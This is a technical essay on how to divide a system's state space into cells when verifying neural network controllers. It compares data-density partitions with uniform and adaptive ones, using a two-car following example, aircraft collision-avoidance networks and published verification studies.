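The record and the restriction are compatible. Waymo said the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they do not appear in the injury figures. Even if they had caused injuries, the average would barely have changed. A reduction of 841 injury crashes, or 82 per cent, implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, so ten more in construction zones would lower the reduction to 81 per cent.

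Reported failures of self-driving cars in construction zones are a poor test of the claim that networks fail more often where data are thin. News reports cover the incidents but not the construction zones that the cars handled correctly, so there is no error rate to compare with the rate in ordinary driving. They also do not show how many road closures the training data contained. The cause could be a lack of examples, but it could equally be a fault in the sensors, the maps or the rules for choosing a route.

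These reports also provide no evidence about coarse cells, because none of them describes a partition of the car's state space that could have been too coarse. A driverless car reacts to camera images and other sensor data, which have far too many variables for a grid.

### Errors where data are plentiful

Networks also fail close to their training data. Willers and colleagues list brittleness as a major concern because noise, a change in the weather or a slight rotation can make a network misclassify an image. An attacker can also cause a misclassification with a small, deliberately designed change. The original image can be an ordinary one that the network classifies correctly.

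Whether this counts as a failure in a dense region depends on what "dense" means. The altered image is close to a real one, so by distance it lies in a well-sampled area. But recordings would almost never contain that exact pattern of noise, so by probability it may be very rare. Distance is usually the relevant measure in verification, because a cell contains every state between its boundaries, however improbable. Small cells around common states are therefore useful, and an engineer should keep some of them when adding small cells elsewhere.

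The collision avoidance networks show something similar with only a few variables. Many of the VerticalCAS counterexamples lie where the advice changes from climb to descend. There is no reason to think the table has fewer points there than on either side. The network errs because it approximates the table with a smooth function, which leaves its boundary slightly off. For a controller that chooses from a short list of actions, the boundaries between actions may be a better guide to errors than data density.

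Errors can also depend on how the system moves. Julian and Kochenderfer found that VerticalCAS might no longer prevent collisions if the pilot took up to three seconds to respond. The network kept reversing its advice because the pilot had not yet followed the previous instruction. Limiting the network to one reversal made the proof hold again, without new training data.

### Limits of density estimates

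All of these comparisons require engineers to identify the rare states, which is easy with two variables. In the car example, the band below 20 m holds 300 of the 10,000 samples, and a count of that size would typically vary by only about 6 per cent by chance.

With six variables and ten intervals per axis, the same 10,000 samples would be spread over a million cells. At least 99 per cent would be empty, so nearly every state would count as rare and the label would no longer help decide where to look. Larger cells would contain more samples, but the estimate would combine dangerous states with harmless ones, as a coarse partition does.

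Density also depends on the choice of coordinates. The HorizontalCAS table has the same number of bearings at every distance, so the data look evenly spread in distance and angle. Measured in feet along a circle around the aircraft, the same points are ten times as dense at 1,000 ft as at 10,000 ft. A state can therefore be rare in one coordinate system and common in another, even with the same data and network. An engineer who reports that failures lie in sparse regions should state the coordinates and check whether the finding holds in others.

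Counting data points doesn't work for images, so researchers train networks to estimate the density instead. These estimates can be badly wrong. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned a higher density to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on.

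A network's confidence is not a reliable sign of where data are thin. Willers and colleagues cite work showing that classifiers tend to be overconfident even near their training data, and that a common type of network can become arbitrarily confident far away from it. They also point out that a network processes pixel values rather than meaning. An image of a situation that people consider rare may have pixel values similar to those of common training images, while a familiar scene in unusual light may have very different ones.

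These problems are less serious for many of the systems that engineers verify by dividing the state space into cells. Such systems often have only two or three variables, so a table of sample counts gives a reasonable estimate of density. The best evidence linking errors to uncommon situations, however, comes mostly from studies of images and board games, where density is hard to define.

### Whether coarse cells have hidden failures

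None of these studies can show that a density-driven partition hid a failure. Julian and Kochenderfer made their cells smaller near collisions, Clavière and colleagues started with equal cells, and Bak and Tran rounded to a regular grid. The Go researchers trained opponents and did not verify anything. Yang and colleagues used density-driven cells, but their handwriting models had no dangerous states to miss.

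The closest case is the state that the PAC method wrongly accepted in Kazemi and colleagues' power network. Their comparison did not vary cell size, so it does not show that smaller cells would have revealed the error.

A direct test would need transitions estimated from samples, since a coarse cell cannot hide a collision when the graph contains every possible transition. ACAS Xu would be a good system to test because Bak and Tran have published the code that finds its collisions. An engineer could simulate 100,000 random encounters at constant altitude, about one of which would end in a collision, and use these runs to build two graphs. One would have density-driven cells, and the other a uniform grid with about the same number of cells. In both graphs, cells without samples would count as unproved. The engineer could then count how many known collisions begin in cells labeled safe in each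 graph. If the count were much higher for the density-driven graph, mainly because of its large cells, that would be the first direct evidence that dividing the state space by data density hides real failures.

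## Deciding how much the frequency of a state should count

There is no direct evidence that failures have gone undetected in cells sized by data density, so an engineer has to choose a partition by deciding which errors matter most. Small cells where samples are plentiful keep the average error low over the states the system usually visits. Keeping the worst error low requires small cells where samples are scarce, too. Both aims are reasonable, and quantization theory gives the number of cells each one requires.

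### Average error and worst-case error

Quantization replaces continuous values with a finite set of values, as digital recording does with sound. A partition quantizes states, because the verifier treats every state in a cell alike. If a cell's centre represents all its states, the error for each state is its distance from that centre.

Gersho (1979), in *Asymptotically Optimal Block Quantization*, works out where the small cells should go if the aim is to minimise the mean of the r-th power of this distance. With r = 2, that is the mean squared error. Let d be the number of state variables, f(x) the share of samples per unit of volume near state x, and λ(x) the share of cells per unit of volume there. The argument has four steps:

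1. With N cells in total, a cell near x has a volume of about 1/(Nλ(x)).
2. A cell's width grows with the d-th root of its volume, so its r-th-power error is proportional to (1/(Nλ(x)))^(r/d).
3. Averaged over all samples, the error is proportional to N^(−r/d) · ∫ f(x)/λ(x)^(r/d) dx.
4. This integral is smallest when λ(x) is proportional to f(x)^(d/(d+r)).

Gersho's derivation is heuristic, but it agrees with Zador's earlier result in an unpublished manuscript. *Zador Theorem for optimal quantization with respect to Bregman divergences* (2026) gives the modern version, which holds for every r above 0.

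The exponent d/(d+r) is less than 1, so the best cell density rises less than proportionally with the data density. With two variables and squared error, the exponent is 1/2, so a region with 100 times the data density of another should have only 10 times the cell density.

Maximum-entropy partitioning aims for equal sample counts, which makes the density of cells proportional to the data density f. Quattrocchi (2024), in *Asymptotics for Optimal Empirical Quantization of Measures*, studies a related problem in which each of n points must represent the same share of the distribution. The density of the points is then roughly proportional to f. Requiring equal shares can't lower the minimum error, because it only rules out options.

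As r increases, the largest errors dominate the mean and the exponent approaches 0. In the limit, only the worst error counts and the best cells are all the same size. This assumes that a given difference between two states matters equally in every region.

### Forty-one cells for two cars

In the car example, the splitting algorithm produced 41 cells. The formula divides the same number among the three bands as follows, with 1 m and 1 m/s each counting as one unit of distance:

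| Aim | 40 to 80 m | 20 to 40 m | Below 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sample counts (maximum entropy) | 29 | 11 | 1 |
| Least mean squared error | 26 | 11 | 4 |
| Least worst-case error (equal cells) | 21 | 10 | 10 |

The near band, the quarter of the state space where collisions happen, gets 1, 4 or 10 cells, depending on the aim. Other values of r give counts in between, such as about 3 cells with r = 1 and 7 or 8 with r = 10.

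The formula is only approximate for so few cells, because it is derived by assuming that the data density hardly changes within a cell. With very few cells, the true error can be smaller than the formula's value, although Gersho writes that for a finite number of cells it can only be larger. For one normally distributed variable and a single cell, the formula gives 2.7 times the variance, while the true error equals the variance.

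The algorithm's 41 cells have a mean squared error of 7.7. The single near cell contributes 2.0 of this, about a quarter, although it holds only 3 per cent of the samples. An engineer could merge three pairs of neighbouring cells in the far band and use the three cells saved to split the near cell into four. The table compares the result with a plain grid.

| Partition | Cells | Mean squared error | Largest distance from a cell's centre |
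|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting algorithm | 41 | 7.7 | 14.1 |
| Three far pairs merged, near cell quartered | 41 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| Grid of 13 gaps by 3 closing speeds | 39 | 6.8 | 4.5 |

Even an engineer who cares only about average error over the recorded samples has a reason to divide the near band. The plain grid does better than the density-driven partition on both measures, with two fewer cells.

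This is partly because the cells happen to have unfavourable shapes, but the formula also predicts little benefit from equal counts here. With two variables and squared error, the integral in step 3 is ∫ f/λ dx, which equals the volume of the state space whether λ equals f (equal counts) or is constant (equal cells). The two arrangements therefore have the same average error, and the best possible arrangement improves on both by only 12 per cent in the car example.

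Which division has the lower mean squared error depends on the number of variables, d. When the data are uneven, equal counts have a higher error than equal cells with one variable, but a lower error with three or more. The exponent d/(d+2) also gets closer to 1 as d grows. An engineer with six state variables therefore has a better argument for following the data than one with two, as long as average error is the right measure.

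### Sensitivity and the cost of failure

Verification depends on where the system goes next, and distance from a cell's centre is only a proxy for that. If a controller brakes much harder at a gap of 10 m than at 12 m, a small difference in gap causes a large difference in motion, so cells in that range should be smaller than cells where the controller does nothing.

*Distributed Scalar Quantization for Computing* (2008) gives a formula for this when one variable x feeds into a computation g. The sensitivity γ(x) is the absolute slope of g at x. With K cells, the mean squared error in the result is about

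(1/12K²) · E[(γ(x)/λ(x))²],

where E is the average over the data. Minimising this in the same way as before makes the cell density proportional to (γ²f)^(1/3), so a region where g is eight times as steep gets four times as many cells for the same amount of data. *Distributed Functional Scalar Quantization Simplified* (2012) describes the effect as moving quantization points to where they can reduce the error in the computation. At constant speed the two cars are equally sensitive everywhere, since the next gap is simply the gap minus the closing speed.

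The formula can account for the severity of failure in a similar way. If an error at state x has severity w(x), the quantity to minimise becomes ∫ w·f/λ^(r/d) dx, and the best cell density is proportional to (w·f)^(d/(d+r)). The next table shows the effect of weighting errors in the near band more heavily than errors elsewhere, for squared error and 41 cells.

| Cost of an error below 20 m, relative to elsewhere | 40 to 80 m | 20 to 40 m | Below 20 m |
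|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 11 | 4 |
| 10 | 22 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 14 | 6 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 3 | 31 |

The engineer does not need to know the exact weight to give errors in the near band. Because the number of cells depends on the square root of the weight, raising the weight from 100 to 1,000 only increases the near band from 21 cells to 31. It would be hard to argue for a weight below 10, since an error in the near band means a crash, while an error in the far band means some unnecessary braking.

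The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how serious errors in each state would have to be for a given partition to be best. Equal cells are best if severity rises exactly as fast as frequency falls, which in the car example makes an error in the near band almost twelve times as serious as one in the far band. Equal sample counts are best only if severity rises with frequency, so an error in the far band would have to be almost twelve times as serious as the same error just behind the leader, in addition to happening more often. I doubt that anyone who uses maximum entropy on a safety problem would defend that weighting if it were stated explicitly.

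Weighting cannot help a region with no samples, because f is zero there and multiplying it by any weight still gives zero cells. A simple remedy is to replace f with a mixture of the recorded distribution and a uniform one. With a uniform share of 10 per cent, the near band would keep at least 2.5 per cent of the cells even if the data contained no gaps below 20 m.

### What rate-distortion theory bounds

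Gersho's formula applies to single states, whereas a verifier follows trajectories. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer extend the idea to trajectories with rate-distortion theory, the information theory of lossy compression. They treat an abstraction as a code. The system draws a starting state, the encoder outputs only the cell containing it, and the decoder returns every trajectory the abstraction allows from that cell.

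The rate is the logarithm of the number of cells. The distortion for one starting state is the squared distance between the real trajectory and the allowed trajectory that strays furthest from it, averaged over the time steps. The overall distortion is the average of this value over all starting states. For any partition, the paper's theorem gives a lower limit on the overall distortion for a given number of cells, and a lower limit on the number of cells for a given overall distortion. Both limits depend on how complicated the system's motion is.

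The proof uses the smallest ball that encloses the set of allowed trajectories. The squared distance from the real trajectory to the furthest allowed one is at least the squared distance from the real trajectory to the ball's centre plus the ball's squared radius. Known results on compression limit how small the first term can be on average. There is also a limit on how small the second term can be, because a fixed number of sets must together cover all the real trajectories.

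The measure combines a worst case over trajectories with an average over starting states. It uses an average because rate-distortion theory deals with messages drawn at random, so the starting state needs a probability distribution. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer suggest a uniform one, since the person building an abstraction does not know where the system will start and considers every start equally likely. They add that a different distribution may be used if the system is known to follow it.

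For the cars, the near band has a weight of 25 per cent under a uniform distribution and 3 per cent under the recorded one. Recordings of ordinary driving are a poor candidate for a known distribution of starting states if the cars must never collide from any start.

Soundness does not depend on this choice, because, as Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer point out, their theory only measures how precise an abstraction is.

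Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer test the bound on two systems. The first doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. Its best possible abstraction has equal cells and about twice the distortion given by the bound. For the second, a nonlinear system with three variables, they built uniform grids of 1,000 to a million cells and found distortions about 100 times the bound. Squared error in three dimensions falls with the 2/3 power of the number of cells, so a partition that reached the bound could match a grid's distortion with about a thousandth of the cells. They do not construct such a partition, and the actual reduction may be much smaller. The second system comes from equations rather than recordings, so its result is not evidence for fitting the cells to data, and any reduction would have to come from fitting them to the system's motion.

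### Inputs that never occur

The best argument for letting data density guide verification comes from networks that process images. Nearly every possible arrangement of pixels is noise that no camera would produce. A verifier that searches all of these arrangements will find failures, but investigating those failures will mostly waste an engineer's time.

Toledo, Shriver and colleagues tested a way to avoid this in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (2021). They trained a generative model to turn a short list of random numbers into an image resembling the training data, then connected its output to the network's input. The tools searched over the random numbers instead of the pixels, so every counterexample was an image that the model could generate.

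The experiments used seven tools, four that only look for violations and three that can also prove there are none. They covered two networks, one that recognises clothing and one that steers a drone, and 93 generative models. How typical a counterexample is was scored by its similarity to a reconstruction from a separate, larger model, with 1 meaning the two images are identical.

On the clothing network, the median similarity rose from under 0.1 to above 0.6. Most counterexamples found without a generative model looked like random noise, while many found with one were recognisable as boots, trousers or sandals. The tools also found fewer counterexamples when they used a generative model. In 100 runs, the attack method DeepFool found 56 with one and 74 without.

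One verifier, nnenum, could also prove properties that it could not prove for unrestricted inputs. Toledo and colleagues report 25 proved problems, but there were only 20 properties and each tool ran five times on each, so the 25 must include repeats and may cover as few as five properties.

These proofs cover very little, because the generative model's images form a two-dimensional sheet in a space of 784 pixels, and a real photograph of a shoe will almost never lie exactly on that sheet. The model had only two random numbers as input and 24 hidden neurons, which kept the problem small enough for the verifiers. Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that such proofs need a guarantee that the model represents the real inputs faithfully.

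Counterexamples found with a generative model tended to have higher similarity scores than the median for genuine test images. This may only mean that smooth, blurry pictures are easy to reconstruct, but it could also mean that the search stays among the most ordinary inputs and misses unusual but real ones.

The drone experiment shows how much depends on the choice of model. Each of the ten properties limits how sharply the drone may turn at a given predicted risk of collision. Toledo and colleagues searched for violations of each property five times, always with the same attack method.

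| Images searched | Properties violated | Violations in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Any pixels | 10 of 10 | 50 |
| From a variational autoencoder | 6 of 10 | 28 |
| From a generative adversarial network | 2 of 10 | 9 |

Both generative models were trained on the same photographs, but four properties fail under one and not the other. Toledo and colleagues argue that a violation that disappears when a generative model is used probably lay outside the data distribution. But the violation may also have involved a real situation that the model failed to learn, and generative models tend to be worst at situations with the fewest examples.

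### Verifying only the likeliest inputs

With the models that Toledo and colleagues use, it is hard to tell what share of real inputs a proof covers. *VeriFlow* (2026), by Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, addresses this with a flow model, a network that converts simple random numbers into data and can also run backwards. The model stretches volume by the same factor everywhere, so the most likely region of the random numbers corresponds exactly to the most likely region of the learned data distribution. An engineer can therefore seek a proof over, say, the most likely 90 per cent. Existing verifiers can process the model because it consists of linear pieces.

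Their experiment tests whether tiny changes to images of handwritten zeros can alter a classifier's answer. One proof covering a whole region of images took 3.7 seconds. Checking images one at a time exceeded that after about 160 to 170 images, depending on the tool. The test set has around 1,000 examples of each digit.

However, the verifier behaved erratically when it had to handle several networks at once, so they searched a much smaller region than planned, a box containing less than 1 per cent of the likely region. They concede that the timings may be optimistic. The flow model also failed one of their two kinds of fit test. They conclude that its likely region contains most of the real data but probably also some unrealistic images. For a safety proof, including unrealistic images is better than leaving out real ones, because extra images can only make the proof harder.

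Abu Zaid and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives up any guarantee over the whole input space. This may be acceptable for images, but it would be disastrous for the two cars, because the most likely 97 per cent of the samples are exactly those with gaps of 20 m or more. A proof for that region would succeed immediately, since no car there can reach the car ahead within a second, but it would leave out every state from which a collision could occur within that time.

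### Weighting cells by expected use

It is also possible to check every cell and bring in frequency only at the end. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, estimate the probability that a classifier gets its next input wrong. They divide the input space into small cells of equal size and compute

probability of failure = Σ (probability that an input falls in cell i) × (failure rate in cell i).

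The first factor comes from the operational profile, the software engineering term for how often users will present each kind of input. Weighting by use can raise or lower the estimated failure rate. In a test problem with two variables and 62,500 cells, weighting raised the average failure rate from 0.30 to 0.49 per cent, because most errors lay along a boundary between two classes that ran through the most frequently used part of the space. For a network that reads handwritten digits, weighting reduced the estimate from 10.7 to 3.7 per cent.

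I think this uses frequency better than maximum entropy does, because it separates where to look from how much each finding counts. A rare cell still gets its own failure rate, which an engineer can see and worry about even if the cell barely affects the total.

Images produce too many cells to check them all, so Zhao and colleagues check only the most used ones. They suggest continuing until these cover, for example, 99 per cent of expected use, then assigning the rest either a worst-case failure rate of 1 or the average rate of the checked cells. Suppose an engineer did this for the cars, counted a state as a failure if it leads to a collision within a second, and left the near band unchecked. The worst-case rate would give a failure probability of 3 per cent, high enough that someone would investigate, while the average rate would give zero.

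Cells without data cause a further difficulty, because nobody knows the right answer there. The method samples random inputs from the cell and treats the network's most common answer as correct. If the network is wrong for 90 per cent of the cell, the method accepts the wrong answer and estimates a failure rate of 10 per cent instead of 90. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is strong if such regions exist, and they suggest paying people to label inputs there.

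### When past frequency is a poor guide

All these methods assume that future use will resemble the data, and it often does not. Zhao and colleagues note that engineers tend to collect balanced training data because they do not know how people will use the system, or because they expect use to change. Zhao and colleagues propose estimating the operational profile while the system is running and watching for sudden shifts.

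Suppose the carmaker's recordings come from motorways, but the cars are sold in a city where 15 per cent of driving is at gaps below 20 m. With equal cells and separate weights, the engineer changes the weights and adds up the results again. With the density-driven partition, the near band is still one cell that the verifier cannot prove safe. Equal sample counts would give that band about 6 of the 41 cells, so the engineer has to build a new partition and repeat the proofs. Until then, the cars are driving in the least examined part of the state space.

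Frequency is also the wrong weight when someone else chooses the state, as the programs that beat KataGo did. This can happen on the road without an attacker, since a driver who brakes sharply to punish a tailgater can put the car behind into the near band whenever he likes. In such cases the worst-case measure is the right one, and f should drop out of the formula.

### "Cannot occur" and "has not been recorded"

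The argument that verifying some inputs is wasteful applies to inputs that cannot occur, but the methods based on it exclude inputs that are unlike the data. Abu Zaid and colleagues group the two together, listing noise and regions with very few training samples as examples of inputs that may not need verification. Toledo and colleagues say a network's behaviour away from its data distribution should count as undefined. This fairly describes how training works, but a network controlling a car will still act when the car reaches such a state.

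Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extend the method of Zhao and colleagues in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They note that some empty cells will fill as more data arrive, while most will stay empty because they correspond to nothing physically plausible, but they treat both kinds alike for simplicity.

Counting samples cannot distinguish impossible states from rare ones, since a region that has none of 10,000 samples may still account for 3 in 10,000 future ones. Distinguishing them requires an argument from outside the data. In the limit-cycle system of Yang and Xiang, the equation of motion keeps any run that starts within 2.2 of the centre inside that circle. If all runs start there, an engineer can leave everything outside the circle as one large cell, or drop it, and lose nothing. However, no equation rules out a car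 being 5 m behind its leader and closing at 8 m/s. That state is missing from the recordings only because no crash occurred during recording.

For systems with a few physical variables, arguments that some states cannot occur usually exclude only a small part of the state space, since most combinations of distance and speed can happen. The case for following data density is therefore weakest for these systems, which are the ones whose state spaces engineers can actually divide into cells. Even a sound physical argument may not cover every input the network receives, because the inputs are measurements and can be wrong. For example, a badly calibrated radar can measure the distance between two cars as −1 m.

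## Choosing between uniform and adaptive partitions

If data density is a poor basis for sizing cells, an engineer can use a uniform partition, whose cells are all the same size, or an adaptive partition based on a different quantity. An adaptive partition has small cells only where some measured quantity triggers a split. In maximum-entropy partitioning, that quantity is the sample count. Most other adaptive rules never count samples, and some put their smallest cells right next to a collision. An engineer can judge a rule by checking what triggers a split and whether a rare dangerous state would trigger one.

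### Equal cells everywhere

In a uniform grid, each region gets cells in proportion to its volume. In the car example, the band below 20 m gets a quarter of the cells, however few recordings come from it. The engineer also knows the size of the largest cell in advance.

Uniform grids are also easy to program. In *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022) divide each axis evenly so they don't need to store a list of which states belong to which cell.

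The drawback of a uniform partition is that it needs many cells, because cells narrow enough for a gap of 5 m are just as narrow at 70 m, where nothing urgent can happen. An engineer who already knows which states are dangerous can vary the cell size by hand, as Julian and Kochenderfer did when they used smaller cells near a collision.

### Splitting where the network changes its decision

Katz and colleagues start with one cell that covers the whole state space. A verification tool lists every piece of advice the network could give somewhere in the cell. If the list has more than one entry and the cell is above a minimum size, the algorithm splits the cell and checks the parts. Large cells remain only where the tool has shown that the network always gives the same advice.

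The faster version of the algorithm first runs the network at the corners of the cell. If the decisions at the corners differ, the algorithm splits the cell without calling the tool, and only along the axes where neighbouring corners differ. If the decisions are all the same, the tool still checks the whole cell, because the decision could be different somewhere inside it. A cell has 2ⁿ corners for n inputs, which is 16 for the four inputs here but too many to check for an image.

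The table gives the time needed to find the network's possible advice in every cell. The simpler model fixes the other aircraft's vertical speed.

| Splitting rule | Simpler model | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid at the minimum size | 235.5 s | 16,000 s (estimated) |
| Split mixed cells along every axis | 21.9 s | 2,500 s |
| Split mixed cells where corners differ | 5.5 s | 656 s |

Katz and colleagues estimated how long the grid would take on the full model by extrapolating from the time to check one of the smallest cells. The best adaptive version was about 24 times as fast as that estimate.

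This rule ignores data density, but it can still leave a rare, dangerous region undivided. Suppose the follower's network brakes as hard as it can at every gap below 20 m. The network then makes the same decision throughout the near band, so the algorithm leaves the band as one cell, as maximum-entropy partitioning does.

In the aircraft study, splitting by decision alone produced 340,000 cells on the simpler model. The resulting upper limit on the probability of a near-collision 40 seconds ahead was 1.0, the highest possible probability, so it gave no information about safety.

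Axis-aligned cells also fit a slanted decision boundary badly. In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) describe a robot that passes an obstacle on one side or the other, depending on exactly where it starts. A single box around both routes also covers the obstacle, so the verifier raises a false alarm. Dividing the starting states by route would solve the problem, but they note that this requires splitting the states perfectly along the boundary the network has learned, which is difficult in practice.

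### Splitting where the risk varies

Katz and colleagues therefore added a second rule, which applies while the model checker calculates the risk. The checker starts with a collision probability of 1 for collision cells and 0 for all others, then updates each cell's probability using those of the cells that can follow it. An action can have several outcomes, for example because a pilot responds late, and each outcome can lead to several cells. For each outcome, the algorithm subtracts the lowest probability among these next cells from the highest. If the largest difference exceeds a threshold, it splits the cell being updated.

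This rule would immediately split the undivided near cell in the car example. Some of its states lead to a collision, where the collision probability is 1, and others lead to a gap of almost 30 m, where it is far lower. A cell at 70 m leads only to cells with almost no risk, so the rule leaves it whole. The rule creates small cells where safe and dangerous outcomes lie close together, regardless of how many samples are there.

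The results on the simpler aircraft model show how the threshold affects the upper limit on the collision probability:

| Rules in use | Threshold | Cells | Time | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | None | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Decisions and risk | 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| Decisions and risk | 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Decisions and risk | 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
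| Also split where actions differ in risk | 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

The threshold has to be small because, in a cell that passes the test, assuming the worst next cell can overstate the probability by up to the threshold at every step. Over 40 one-second steps, a threshold of 0.1 allows a total error of 4, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1, while 0.005 allows 0.2. The last rule in the table, which splits a cell if its possible actions carry different risks, quadrupled the computing time and lowered the limit only slightly.

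The 8.9 million cells are about 4 per cent of the 236 million in a uniform grid at the finest resolution. Katz and colleagues did not run the model checker on that grid, so the two partitions can be compared by number of cells but not by accuracy.

On the full model, the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores and gave a limit of 0.0605. In the cell with this value, both aircraft are descending steeply, the equipped one at almost 100 ft/s (6,000 ft per minute). Recordings of ordinary flights would contain very few such states. The reported limit is the highest value among all cells 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, so this unusual state determines it.

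### Splitting what the verifier cannot prove

A more direct approach is to split a cell whenever the verifier cannot determine whether the property holds there. Clavière and colleagues did this with their starting cells for ACAS Xu, and Li and colleagues describe a verifier that works the same way.

In the car example, suppose the verifier must determine whether the cars collide within one second at constant speed. It starts with the near cell, halves both sides of every undecided cell, and stops dividing a cell once all its states are safe or all collide. The table compares the resulting number of cells with the number in a uniform grid of the same resolution.

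| Smallest cells | Uniform grid | Split only if undecided | Share of near band undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m by 10 m/s | 4 | 4 | 25% |
| 5 m by 5 m/s | 16 | 7 | 12.5% |
| 2.5 m by 2.5 m/s | 64 | 13 | 6.3% |
| 1.25 m by 1.25 m/s | 256 | 25 | 3.1% |
| 0.625 m by 0.625 m/s | 1,024 | 49 | 1.6% |

Both partitions leave the same states undecided, but the adaptive one needs 49 cells instead of 1,024. It needs fewer because it keeps splitting only the cells on the line between safe and colliding states. Since the line is one-dimensional and the plane is two-dimensional, halving the cell width doubles the number of cells along the line but quadruples the number in the uniform grid.

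With six variables, the boundary has five dimensions, so halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells along it by 32, compared with 64 for a uniform partition of the whole space. Adaptive splitting therefore postpones the curse of dimensionality but does not remove it.

This rule suits rare dangerous states if the verifier computes transitions soundly. A cell that might lead to a collision remains undecided until the verifier splits it, whether or not anyone has recorded a sample there. The splitting needs a limit, however, because cells on the boundary stay undecided at every size. When the verifier reaches that limit, the engineer should count any cells still undecided as unproved.

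### Splitting after a false alarm

Counterexample-guided refinement, the method of Clarke and colleagues, starts with a coarse partition and splits a cell only after it has caused a false alarm:

1. The model checker searches the graph for a path that breaks the requirement. If there is none, the proof is complete.
2. If the checker finds a path, the algorithm follows it through the real system and computes which states a run could have reached at each step.
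3. If some run can follow the path to the end, the violation is real and the algorithm reports it.
4. Otherwise there is a cell where the path breaks. Real runs arrive in one part of it, but only another part leads on. The algorithm separates the two parts and starts again.

This method removes the two-second false alarm that the undivided near cell caused for a follower starting 25 to 30 m behind its leader. Real runs that enter the near cell after one second have gaps between 15 and 20 m, while only states with gaps below 10 m lead to a collision in the next second. Cutting the near cell at 10 m separates these two groups of states. The new graph has no path to a collision within two seconds, so the proof succeeds with one additional cell.

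The cut depends on how the cars move and on the requirement, not on data density. A rare region gets small cells as soon as larger ones prevent a proof. However, the resulting partition is specific to the requirement, so changing the requirement from two seconds to three may produce new false alarms and require further cuts.

The method also stops at the first real violation. For example, when checking whether any car in the near band can collide within a second, it stops once it finds a car 3 m behind its leader and closing at 8 m/s. The engineer then knows that the band contains a dangerous state, but has to keep splitting the undecided cells to find out which other states are safe.

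The method can fail completely if the transitions come from samples, because the graph may lack the arrow to a collision. The model checker then finds no violation in the first step, and the algorithm stops without dividing the near band. The rules based on risk and failed proofs have the same weakness, because they also depend on the graph containing that arrow.

### Splitting boxes that grow too fast

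Some tools follow a box of starting states forward in time instead of building a graph. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, track only the lower and upper limits of the box. This doubles the number of variables, but a single simulated trajectory of the enlarged system encloses every real trajectory that starts in the box. Each box takes so little time to compute that an engineer can use many. Their tool, ReachMM, divides the starting states once, before the run.

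The algorithm in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) continues splitting boxes during the run. Splitting depends on the contraction rate, which measures how fast a box shrinks or grows. At each control step, the algorithm follows the box for a fraction of the step and estimates how wide it will be at the end. If that width exceeds a limit, it returns to the start of the step and cuts the box in half along every axis.

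Suppose the limit is 0.1 and a box 0.08 wide grows by 3 per cent in the first tenth of a step. At that rate it would grow by 34 per cent over the whole step, to about 0.108, so the algorithm splits it.

Computing bounds on the network usually takes the most time, so the algorithm computes them only for boxes up to a chosen depth of splitting. Smaller boxes reuse the bounds of the larger box they came from.

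Harapanahalli and colleagues compare five tools on a double integrator, a system in which the controller sets an object's acceleration and the state is its position and speed. The starting states form a square with sides of 0.5. Each tool computes a set that must contain every state the system can reach after five steps, so a smaller area means a tighter estimate. They test each tool with both quick and thorough settings and average its running time over 100 runs.

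| Tool | Splitting rule | Quick: time and area | Thorough: time and area |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachMM-CG | Contraction rate | 0.08 s, 0.10 | 0.83 s, 0.0075 |
| ReachMM | Uniform | 0.26 s, 0.15 | 1.47 s, 0.0090 |
| ReachLP-Uniform | Uniform | 0.21 s, 0.15 | 3.15 s, 0.010 |
| ReachLP-GSG | Guided by simulations | 0.91 s, 0.53 | 2.16 s, 0.088 |
| ReachLipBnB | Branch and bound | 0.96 s, 0.54 | 3.68 s, 0.012 |

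The tools also differ in how they bound the network and the motion, so the fairest comparisons are between tools from the same family. With thorough settings, the contraction rule took 43 per cent less time than uniform ReachMM and gave a 17 per cent smaller area. The adaptive rule did badly in the ReachLP family. With thorough settings, it was faster than the uniform version, but its area was almost nine times as large. With quick settings, it was slower and less accurate.

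The contraction rule is not always more accurate either. In the second test, the tools followed a vehicle with four state variables for 1.25 seconds. With one setting, the adaptive version reduced the running time from 4.3 to 2.6 seconds, but the volume of the final box rose from 0.80 to 0.99. With a stricter width limit, the adaptive version took 3.3 seconds and the volume was 0.79.

For the two cars at constant speed, the contraction rule would produce roughly equal cells. A box that covers 5 m of gaps and 5 m/s of closing speeds covers 10 m of gaps one second later, whether it started near the leader or far away. Rare and dangerous states therefore get the same resolution as common ones. If a network reacted sharply in some region, boxes there would grow faster and the rule would split them more.

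### Using simulated runs without following their density

Despite the poor result for ReachLP-GSG, Rober and colleagues use samples successfully, but in almost the opposite way to maximum entropy. Their method computes a box that must contain every state from which the system can reach a dangerous region. To make this box as small as possible, they first draw random states and put a rectangle around those that reach the region. The box must include this whole rectangle, so splitting inside it cannot make the box smaller. The first cut therefore puts all the samples that reach the region on one side, and the algorithm then repeatedly splits the piece farthest from the rectangle.

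The algorithm therefore places the small cells where no sample reached the dangerous region. It sets a cell aside as safe only if a calculation shows that none of the cell's states can reach that region, so it still treats a rare dangerous state as dangerous even if the samples missed it. The samples affect how quickly the method works, but not whether its answer is sound.

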